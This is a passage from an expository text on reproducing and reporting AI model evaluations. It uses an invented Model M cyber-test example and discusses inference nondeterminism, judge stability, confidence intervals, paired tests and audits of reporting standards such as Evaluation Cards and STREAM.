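These reasons apply much more to some artefacts than to others. A table of task numbers, scores, token counts and how each run ended reveals no attack methods, test questions or personal data, so a developer that withholds it because its tasks are hazardous is withholding more than it needs to.

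### Model M's artefacts

In the invented record, the developer decides on access separately for each artefact.

| Artefact | Entry for Model M | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | Version 1.2, sealed on 6 March; five practice tasks published as examples | Vetted reviewers, on the developer's servers |
| Prompts | One template | Anyone |
| Harness commit | Release 3.4, with no uncommitted changes | Vetted reviewers |
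| Container image and lockfile | Stored with their hashes | Vetted reviewers |
| Request and response logs | Every call, including M's private reasoning | The developer |
| Transcripts | All 200, sealed message by message on 13 March; private reasoning withheld | Vetted reviewers |
| Grader outputs | 200 verdicts, with M's final answers | Vetted reviewers |
| Per-task scores | Task number, time, tokens used, how the run ended, score | Anyone |
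| Exclusion log | No exclusions; three restarts under the sealed rule | Anyone |
| Analysis code | A short script that counts successes and divides by 200 | Anyone |

In 43 failures, the run stopped before M had finished, 12 because of a crash and 31 because M reached its token limit. Anyone can identify these failures from the public per-task scores alone. The developer should rerun the 12 crashed tasks with the original settings and report the results separately from any rerun of the other 31 with more tokens. Only the first rerun would complete the March test, because raising the token limit changes the protocol.

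## Reproducibility: when a second result agrees with the first

Suppose a vetted reviewer gets access to Model M's March snapshot, with the misuse filter off. She reruns the 200 tasks with the developer's harness and script, and M solves 14. Whether this reproduces the developer's result of 8 depends on how much agreement she requires.

| Standard of agreement | What has to match | Model M's re-run |
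|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | Every token of every transcript | Fails almost certainly, since M ran at temperature 1 |
| Identical scores | The number of successes | Fails, 14 against 8 |
| Scores within a tolerance | The difference stays within a limit set beforehand | Depends on the limit |
| Same conclusion | Both scores fall on the same side of 5% | Fails, 7% against 4% |

Two results can meet one of the last two standards and fail the other. Scores of 4% and 5.5% might be within a sensible tolerance but support opposite conclusions about the threshold, while scores of 0.5% and 4% are far apart but support the same conclusion.

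Runs with identical scores can also differ in behaviour, since M could solve eight tasks in each of two runs without solving any task twice. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that language models solved different problems each time they attempted the same programming contests. MiniMax-M2's average chess-style rating went from 1832 to 1503 to 1483 over three runs, while Kimi K2's stayed within 29 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the scoring program gave the same score to different sequences of actions, so the closely matching scores showed only that the scorer was stable.

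For a safety claim, it matters which tasks M solves. If M solves the same eight every time, a reviewer knows which attacks to worry about. If it solves a different eight each time, an attacker who can retry will succeed on more than 4% of the tasks.

### Why temperature zero does not give identical outputs

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token. At temperature 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that evaluations and model judges commonly rely on this assumption, which is often false.

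The problem starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, with three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. In a language model the differences are usually tiny. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, even a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from different text.

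*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the main cause of the changing order is *batching*, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. The *kernels*, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. People often blame parallel hardware instead, on the theory that a chip's cores add their numbers in whatever order they finish, but when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit. The order is fixed for any given batch, but a user can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment. A fixed seed doesn't help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls only the random sampling.

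Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These kernels were slower, and a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the same approach.

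Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same output on different hardware. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), earlier research found that a reasoning model's outputs and accuracy at temperature 0 can change with the numerical precision and with the type and number of graphics processors.

Two runs of the same evaluation can give different answers but almost the same score. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same command twice to test a Llama model on 25,282 questions. About 330 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the score differed by 0.02 percentage points.

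Agent tests are usually smaller, and the agent has many more chances to take a different path. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The grader contributed to this spread because it wrote new criteria for each task in every run.

### Zhu and Zhang's replay study

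Zhu and Zhang originally wanted to find out whether a model can predict from a half-finished solution if the final answer will be right. Before testing this, they required their judge to pass stability checks with thresholds fixed in advance. It never passed, so their paper is about the judge instead.

In the first campaign, a model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge was a dated snapshot of a hosted Qwen model at temperature 0. It read the first 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a solution's steps and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements during the same run. The probabilities barely moved, with a median change of 0.0067 against a limit of 0.03. But the ranking of the four solutions was much less stable. The median Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated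 ones, was 0.400 against a required 0.90.

The judge failed largely because it had so little to rank. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, and the judge gave many of the solutions almost the same probability. The median of the smallest gaps between probabilities was about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the judge's normal variation. More data would probably not have helped. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design with 500 readings per measurement, or 748,000 calls in total, and it failed the check in all 500 attempts.

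The second campaign ended with the next-day replay described earlier. The judge ranked ten solutions in a single reply and returned the same ranking for 78 of 100 repeated requests, below the required 99%.

The same replays look much better when scored by pairs. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, so 100 rankings contain 4,500, and 4,436 of these kept their order. That is an agreement of 0.986. A ranking counts as unchanged only if all 45 of its pairs survive, and if each pair did so independently, the expected share of unchanged rankings would be

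$$0.986^{45} \approx 0.53$$

The real figure was higher because the reversals clustered. Of the 22 changed rankings, 11 had one swapped pair each, and the other 11 contained the remaining 53 reversals. The judge's first choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 replays. Someone who picked the measure afterwards could have reported 78%, 95% or 98.6% agreement. Zhu and Zhang had committed to the strictest measure, and they recommend choosing one that fits the use. For example, if a study needs only the best solution, the relevant figure is 95%.

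The researchers first suspected that the service had changed overnight. To test this, they replayed the 100 requests five times on each of two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between sessions on the same day and 0.800 between sessions on different days, so waiting overnight made almost no difference. Five more days of testing gave 0.815 and 0.810. So if a reviewer replays such requests the next morning and finds that a fifth of the rankings have changed, that is not evidence that the service was updated.

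Zhu and Zhang then repeated the test with four providers and with an open-weight model on their own server, which used batch-invariant kernels.

| Where the judge ran | Rankings that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 74.0% |
| Qwen | 77.5% |
| OpenAI | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek | 87.9% |
| Own server, quiet | 98.7% |
| Own server, with eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

The rows for hosted services give medians for sessions on the same day, and none of the four did noticeably worse across days. Each provider ran a different model, so the table doesn't show whose servers are most stable. The rows for the private server include only well-formed replies. If malformed rankings count as disagreements, the figures drop to 92.8% and 83.0%, and the quiet server's lead over DeepSeek shrinks to about six points.

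The private server's two rows are the most informative comparison because only the load changed. Under heavy load, disagreement rose from 1.28% to 10.75%. Batch-invariant kernels should have prevented this, and they did give Thinking Machines Lab 1,000 identical replies on a different setup. It is unclear why the results differed, but the increase suggests that evaluators should test a server under realistic load before relying on batch-invariant kernels. Heavy load can cause as much disagreement as Zhu and Zhang saw on the commercial services, although they do not claim that it was the cause there.

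Zhu and Zhang also caution against generalising from their results. All the ranking tests used arithmetic problems, and the task design produced the near-ties, so a judge comparing clearly different answers could be much more stable. The study also covered only four providers, not the whole industry. Zhu and Zhang conclude that researchers should measure a judge's normal variation before setting a threshold for it, not that model judges are unusable.

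### What 8 and 14 out of 200 can show

A score from a sample of tasks has a margin of error. The *Wilson interval* gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, Model M's 8 out of 200 gives an interval of about 2.0% to 7.7%, and the reviewer's 14 out of 200 gives about 4.2% to 11.4%. Both intervals include the 5% threshold, so neither run establishes whether M is above or below it.

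To check whether the two scores differ by more than chance, the reviewer could treat them as independent samples. Together they contain 22 successes in 400 attempts, or 5.5%, so

$$z = \frac{0.07 - 0.04}{\sqrt{0.055 \times 0.945 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 1.3$$

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 19% of the time. The re-run is therefore compatible with the original result, even though it contradicts the developer's conclusion. That conclusion was already fragile, because the top of the interval would have fallen below 5% only if M had solved at most 3 of the 200 tasks. At a success rate of 4%, the developer would have needed more than 1,800 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 5%.

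These calculations treat the 200 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on a fixed set of items) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on all potential items like them). The developer's claim depends on generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to its 200 exercises. But a reviewer who repeats those exercises mainly learns about benchmark accuracy, which can vary much less between runs. Suppose M has an even chance of solving each of 16 tasks and no chance of solving the rest. It would average 8 successes but reach 14 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so 14 would be strong evidence of a change.

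Repeating the same tasks also does little to narrow the interval for generalized accuracy. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in M's success rate from task to task, $\mu_w$ the average variance between attempts at one task, and $R$ the number of runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

More runs shrink only the second term. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. Counting every attempt as an independent trial is a common mistake. In Zhou's data, it made the interval about half the correct width for new problems, but twice the correct width for the fixed set.

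### Comparing the runs task by task

Since both runs used the same tasks, the reviewer can do better than compare totals. Some tasks are hard in both runs and some are easy in both, and a *paired* analysis removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. In terms of variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

so the more the two runs agree about which tasks are hard, the smaller the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practicable. In a typical case that Kübler and colleagues work through, an unpaired comparison overstates the margin of error by a factor of about 2.2.

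For tasks that M either solves or fails, Kübler and colleagues adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the tasks whose result flipped. If M's chance of solving each task is unchanged, a flip is equally likely in either direction, like a coin toss. Two invented versions of the re-run have the same totals but different flips:

| | Overlapping successes | Scattered successes |
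|---|---|---|
| Solved in both runs | 8 | 2 |
| Solved only in March | 0 | 6 |
| Solved only in the re-run | 6 | 12 |
| Solved in neither | 186 | 180 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.03 | 0.24 |

When the successes overlap, M gains six tasks and loses none. Six coin tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time, so something has probably changed. When the successes are scattered, M seems to solve many tasks by luck, and luck can easily explain the difference. The reviewer can do this calculation only if the developer has published the per-task scores.

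The test assumes that tasks flip independently. If many of them are variants of one puzzle, they may flip together, and the reviewer needs a *clustered* standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains this error for grouped tasks.

Kübler and colleagues also show why a rule of thumb is a poor substitute for the paired test. When they stored part of a Llama model's working memory at lower precision, its score dropped by 0.79 points. A rule that ignores differences under 2 points would have missed this drop, but the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. Counting flipped answers alone would not work either, because another low-precision version flipped almost as many (8.7% against 9.0%) without losing accuracy.

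### Setting a tolerance before the re-run

As with fingerprints, a non-significant difference does not prove agreement. With 200 tasks and independent samples, the reviewer's count would have had to rise to 18 before it differed significantly from the developer's 8. To claim that two scores agree, she should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then show that the measured difference, including its margin of error, stays within that limit.

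Zhu and Zhang recommend running a pilot to measure normal variation, then simulating how often the proposed check would pass. A healthy system should pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. They did not test their own thresholds this way, and estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have shown that no hosted judge of this kind could meet those thresholds.

In an invented pilot, Model M's developer runs the 200 tasks several times. M solves 16 of them about half the time and never solves the others. The developer considers counting two single runs as agreeing if they differ by at most 5 successes. If nothing has changed, the runs will agree 95% of the time. But if M now has an even chance on 32 tasks, its expected score has doubled to 8%, and the check will still pass about 24% of the time. If the developer instead averages five runs on each side and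 allows a difference of 3, the unchanged system passes about 99% of the time and the doubled one less than 0.1%.

The developer has to set the number of runs and the tolerance in advance, and keep every result. If it could keep running the test until two scores matched, or drop the runs that didn't fit, it would eventually get agreement from almost any system. The same applies to judges. In another simulation by Zhu and Zhang, combining five rankings into one raised the agreement between repeats from about 80% to 98%, but that figure is meaningful only if the procedure is set in advance.

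Agreement within even a well-designed tolerance shows only that M behaves as it did on these tasks. To support the claim that M's rate on similar tasks is below 5%, the developer needs more tasks.

### An audit of one study's conclusions

Sarkar checked which conclusions of his own study survived closer examination. The study asked models to list the parts of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions, and repeated each request up to five times. Sarkar measured how well two lists matched by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. The average for each of the eight ranked models was between 0.39 and 0.96. The audit then tested seven claims and assumptions:

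| Claim or assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least reproducible model | Strongly supported; it stayed last in 99% of resamples of the prompts |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most reproducible model | Not supported; it kept first place in 68%, with data from only three prompts |
| The ranking does not depend on how the test campaigns are merged | Another reasonable rule changed the figures for four of the eight models |
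| Results settle after a certain number of runs | True for 80 or 50 of 98 cases, depending on how one reads the tolerance |
| DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models are inaccessible | Withdrawn; a 60-second limit in Sarkar's own software may have been the cause |
| A stable answer is a correct one | Not supported; the two rankings differ |
| Others can run the study again | No; the host had retired four of the eight ranked models |

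Only one of the seven remained strongly supported. The ten of fifteen models that the host withdrew include six that Sarkar tried but did not rank.

The settling result shows why a tolerance needs a unit. The documentation described the tolerance of 0.05 as a share of the average, but the code treated it as 0.05 of an item. The lists averaged between 5 and 18 items, so the code was far stricter than the documentation.

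Sarkar studied an unusual task on a single host and does not claim that other evaluations fail as often. The study shows that conclusions can depend on choices that a reader never sees. Because Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, several of these choices could still be tested after the models were no longer available.

### Finding out why a re-run failed

Sarkar could not determine why the DeepSeek model had failed. The records did not show whether the problem lay with the model, the provider, the time limit, the required output format or the harness, and the host had retired the model. Sarkar also tested eleven models that the host still served. Eight of them failed to return valid output with a limit of 1,500 tokens but succeeded with 8,000, which shows how easily the effect of a setting can be mistaken for a missing ability.

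A reviewer whose result differs from the original should check one possible cause at a time, starting with those that don't require new runs.

| Possible cause | What to check | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete runs | Crashes, timeouts, refusals and token limits in both sets of logs | The tasks that flipped ended abnormally in one run |
| Grader | Both scoring programs on both sets of transcripts | They disagree about the same transcript |
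| Chance | The flips, then several more runs | Flips go both ways in similar numbers |
| Protocol | Both harnesses on the same snapshot | The score follows the harness |
| System | Both snapshots or endpoints with the same harness, and behavioural fingerprints | The score follows the system, and the fingerprints differ |

A difference may have more than one cause, so the reviewer shouldn't stop at the first plausible one. If part of the difference is still unexplained after all these checks, she should report that.

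Suppose Model M solves the original eight tasks plus six more in the reviewer's run. She checks the March logs and finds that all six are among the 12 tasks in which the command line crashed. On the other 188 tasks, the two runs agree exactly. M has probably not changed. The crashes made the March score too low, so 7%, which is over the threshold, is the better estimate.

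## Reporting standards and what published results omit

The reviewer could trace Model M's six extra successes to crashes because the developer had published how each of the 200 runs ended. Public results often lack much simpler details. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues measured how often such details are missing by applying their Evaluation Cards to more than 100,000 published results.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

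To decide what a report should contain, Reuel and colleagues collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy. Their corpus contains 101,955 results (the paper's abstract gives 101,843) from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from converted evaluation logs, leaderboards and direct contributions, and lean towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

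The audit's basic unit is a *triple* of one model, one benchmark and one metric, located by the five-level path described earlier. Software checks whether each triple records the settings needed to rerun the test. Every triple must include a temperature and a token limit, and triples for agent benchmarks must also include the harness and the run's plan and limits. The software issues a warning if any of these fields is missing.

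| Measure | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one required field missing | 50,461 triples | 96.5% |
| Basic settings present in developers' reports | 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders reported | 0.0% on average |
| Basic settings present in outsiders' reports | The same 180 pairs | 16.6% on average |
| Documentation fields filled in | 635 benchmarks | Median of 10.7% |
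| Only one party reported a score | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs | 98.2% |
| Scores differ by more than the 5% threshold | 181 groups of results on one metric from several organisations | 51.9% |

The token limit was missing from 95.6% of triples and the temperature from 93.9%. In agent tests, the plan and the limits were missing every time.

Most of the lone scores behind the 98.2% seem to come from outsiders rather than the models' developers. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The problem with the lone scores is that nobody has published a second measurement to compare with them.

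The rate of disagreement depended heavily on the denominator. Gaps exceeded the threshold in 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties, but in 51.9% of the 181 metric groups. The larger set of model-benchmark pairs presumably includes many for which the parties had no metric in common, so anyone who cites either figure should say what it counts.

### What the percentages measure

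The rule for missing fields is too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. Model M's record could contain every field listed for agents and still omit that the misuse filter was off, even though turning it off could change the score more than the temperature would. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the check also ignores the random seed, the hardware and whether the system is deterministic. The rule is too strict for tests that don't need even the basic settings. For example, in the version of MMLU that compares the probabilities of the answer letters, the model writes no text, so the token limit is irrelevant and the temperature doesn't change which letter is most probable. The 96.5% therefore doesn't measure the share of results that are impossible to reproduce.

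The 96.5% figure also doesn't measure how often original reports omit a setting, because a developer may give the temperature in an appendix while the leaderboard that supplied the database lists only the score. The average of 0.0% across 180 pairs suggests that the software rarely captures settings from developers' reports. This could be tested by checking the original reports for a random sample of the flagged results. If a fifth of those reports contained the missing settings, the 96.5% would fall to about 77%. Large leaderboards also strongly affect a count of triples, since one that never records the temperature can produce thousands of warnings.

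The documentation figure has a similar weakness. A score of 10.7% means that about 3 of the 28 fields in the audit's schema were filled, and many of the 28 are drawn from automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description, so the median benchmark probably had none, however well its creators had documented it. Two fields were always empty. One of them records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. It exists only in Evaluation Cards and depends on developers to volunteer the information.

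The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues note. Their example warning, about scores that "diverge by 0.07", suggests that they mean an absolute difference on a scale from 0 to 1. If two evaluators each test the same model on 200 freshly drawn questions, and its true accuracy is 50%, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 30% of the time, even if their procedures are identical. With 2,000 questions each, this will happen less than 0.2% of the time. Model M's scores of 4% and 7% differ by less than the threshold, even though they lie on opposite sides of its risk limit.

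### Searching the reports by hand

A smaller study shows that at least some of the details that seem to be missing are in fact absent from public documentation. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short reporting form and try to fill it in for three models, using technical reports, model cards, blog posts and other public sources. Despite the similar name, the project is separate from Evaluation Cards.

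For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, the researchers found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric or prompting method for any of them. Google's documentation listed the languages the model was "trained to work on" but did not show whether anyone had tested it in them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers found no safety evaluations. OLMo 2 is an open model with unusually full documentation, but collecting its results was also slow because the scores were spread over several tables and the researchers often had to look up the metric in other papers. Its safety result was a single average over six datasets, so good scores on some could hide a weakness on another.

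Three models are too few to estimate how common such gaps are. But this search covered the documentation itself, so the gaps it found can't all be due to a database omitting documented information.

The exercise also shows how a form can introduce an error. The EvalCards form has one column for zero-shot results, where the prompt contains no worked examples, and another for "alternative prompting". When Dhar and colleagues could not tell which method a developer had used, they entered the score under "alternative prompting". A reader who sees only the card might conclude that the developer had used worked examples. A form needs a way to record "unknown", which Every Eval Ever provides for missing settings.

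### STREAM and three model reports

Developers publish many of their safety results in *model reports*, also called system cards, which accompany a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what such a report should disclose about benchmarks that test whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society and arrived at 28 criteria in six categories.

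| Category | Criteria | What the report should tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which misuse the test concerns, which scores would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, how the authors made and checked the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers |
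| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why a human comparison would not make sense and what to use instead |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

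At most 23 criteria apply to a single test, because some are alternatives. For example, a report has to describe either human graders or a model judge, unless the evaluator used both. If a developer leaves out a detail because it is dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing the detail to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, but only one made the first assessment for Gemini. All three authors met to settle differences, and the companies' safety teams could object before the scores were final.

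Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met by any report. The reporting on any single test met fewer criteria. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's report reached at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. None of the reports contained an example question, a full account of how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion.

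OpenAI's report on o3 did not discuss how the format of the Virology Capabilities Test might affect its comparison with the older o1, and this omission may have hidden real progress. Both models scored 59%, so a reader could conclude that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer per question, and 59% may have been close to the highest score that such models could reach in that format. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the report, but it could have discussed the limits of the easier format.

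Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. These scores considerably change the impression the report gives, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini. Anthropic's report gave no sample question from its private 33-question test on biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan.

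All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they say reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. They chose companies with relatively detailed reports, so the results probably make the industry's reporting at that time look better than it was. The results are a poor guide to reports from late 2026, because companies have since been able to use STREAM and have released many new models. Counting criteria gives each one the same weight, although omitting the model version harms a reader more than omitting a forecast. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test.

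### What other guidance asks for

In the United States, NIST has drafted guidance for people who run automated tests, "Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models" (NIST AI 800-2). It covers how to choose and run benchmarks, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft from January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the draft, has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

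The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which nine countries and the European Union work together on how to test AI, has changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*, builds on NIST AI 800-2 but still linked to the draft version. It refers readers to NIST for more detail on sampling settings, scoring and evaluation code. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it leaves most questions about agents to other documents.

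The table compares what the Network, STREAM and EvalCards ask for on each of the six items in a citation.

| Item | STREAM checklist | International Network | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pin | Exact model version | Model version and provider | Model name; the tested version for outside risk assessments |
| Fingerprint | Nothing | A rough comparison of early results with published scores | Nothing |
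| Protocol | Questions, scoring method, safeguards, elicitation and number of runs | Prompts, settings, safeguards, test version and code commit | Benchmark, metric, prompting, languages and types of input |
| Grader | Human graders or judge, the process, and agreement with other graders | Judge logs, and a check of the judge against people | Metric; the name of any outside risk assessor |
| Covered dates | Time for interpretation and a forecast, but no test dates | Timestamps, as an example of log metadata | Nothing |
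| Artefacts | An example question and answer; an outside statement about secret details | Full task and judge logs, which the evaluator keeps | Prompts, and links to further code or assessments |
| Binding? | No | No | No |

Fingerprints and dates get the least attention, though a reader needs both to know what a result from a hosted model refers to. The Network's comparison with published scores, which is meant to catch a provider serving a degraded model, is a weak substitute for a fingerprint. The guide suggests running it on a small exploratory set, for instance two to five questions. On five questions, a model with 80% accuracy will get three or fewer right about 26% of the time, and a degraded version with 60% accuracy about 66% of the time, so one such check often can't separate them. The published score may also come without the settings needed for a fair comparison. The guide's advice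 on logs is more useful. It recommends keeping full records of both the tested model and the judge, and labeling each run as debugging, development or final, which helps a reviewer see whether a developer chose the best of several runs.

The binding requirements come from the European Union. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a legal category for the most capable models, must evaluate their models and test them adversarially. Dhar and colleagues suggest that reports on these models include the evidence. A separate Code of Practice describes how providers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and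 reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test itself is sound, and external validity means that its results hold in real conditions.

A provider can hardly show that a result is reproducible without recording the model version, protocol and grader, so the Code implicitly requires much of what the voluntary standards spell out. But a provider that must document a test for a regulator doesn't necessarily have to publish the record, so an outside reviewer of Model M might still see only the 4% figure.

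In July 2026, NIST published another draft, AI 300-1, on documenting datasets and models. NIST plans to submit the finished text to private standards bodies as a proposal, and any resulting standard would also be voluntary.

### The cost of filling in forms

Developers could reasonably object to this paperwork, because their staff already write model reports under pressure to release and each new standard requires similar information in a different layout. Reuel and colleagues share much of this criticism, arguing that checklists take a lot of mental effort, make teams repeat each other's work and leave the results in separate places, and that developers have never widely adopted this kind of documentation. If a standard requires too much, developers may ignore it or fill it with vague sentences.

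Automatic capture answers part of the objection. The harness already has the model name, time, token limit and code version, so nobody should have to type them into a form. Evaluation Cards therefore draws on existing logs and databases and accepts incomplete records. It shows readers what is missing without grading developers. If a prompt setting is missing, readers of the summary view see a plain sentence saying that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model.

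But software can record only what happened in the run. Staff would still have to explain why 200 hacking exercises are a good stand-in for real attacks, state which score would have made the developer delay the release, and note that the developer will turn on a filter for customers. These details resemble the ones that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three reports. Automation would therefore help least with some of the most important details in a safety claim, though it should leave staff more time to write them.

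The amount of detail can also depend on the stakes. STREAM's scoring guide is a step in this direction because it separates the minimum for each criterion from what earns full credit. A blog post that compares two chatbots might need only the snapshot names, the dates and a link to the logs. A claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs the complete record, especially if the score is close to the limit. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of the stakes, because it could call a test minor after getting an awkward result. The rule should depend on how the company uses the result, so any result it cites to justify a release would need full documentation.

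The International Network doesn't say which items an evaluator with little money should put first. Those that nobody can recover later should probably come first. An evaluator can write up her reasons for choosing a benchmark months afterwards, but she can't obtain the returned model name, a sample of ordinary outputs or the transcripts once the provider has changed or retired the model. Saving these costs little at the time of the test, and she can decide later how much to publish.

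### Model M's complete citation

Model M's developer can use two levels of detail. A news release or the main text of a model report could carry this invented short form, with a link to the record:

> Model M (`model-m-2026-03-02`, misuse filter off) solved 8 of 200 tasks (4%; 95% interval 2.0% to 7.7%) in version 1.2 of the developer's private cyber tests. The developer ran the tests from 9 to 13 March 2026, with one attempt per task, and scored them.

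The full record, also invented, brings together the entries from the earlier sections as they stood on 23 March.

| Item | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Claim | M's success rate on tasks of this kind is below 5% |
| Version pin | `model-m-2026-03-02`, same weights as the 23 March release; high reasoning effort, temperature 1; misuse filter off, but on for customers; hashes of the weights (on file) and system prompt (published) |
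| Fingerprint | 31 backend strings; 1,000 responses to 25 everyday prompts; no significant difference from the customer service on 23 March (p = 0.41); no attestation |
| Protocol | All 200 tasks, version 1.2; harness release 3.4; command line without web access; 100,000 tokens and two hours per task; one attempt; plain average; no exclusions, three restarts |
| Grader | The developer's exact-match script, with its commit hash; cheating counts as failure; two outside engineers agreed with all 68 verdicts they checked |
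| Covered dates | Tested 9 to 13 March 2026; offered as evidence until 13 September, or until new weights, new tools or a newly solved task trigger a retest |
| Artefacts | Public: prompt template, per-task scores, exclusion log, analysis code. Vetted reviewers: tasks, harness, software environment, grader outputs and transcripts without private reasoning. Developer only: request and response logs. Tasks sealed on 6 March, transcripts on 13 March |
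| Known limits | The interval includes 5%; 12 runs crashed and 31 reached the token limit; fine-tuning data runs to 20 February, after the tasks were complete |
| Corrections | None |

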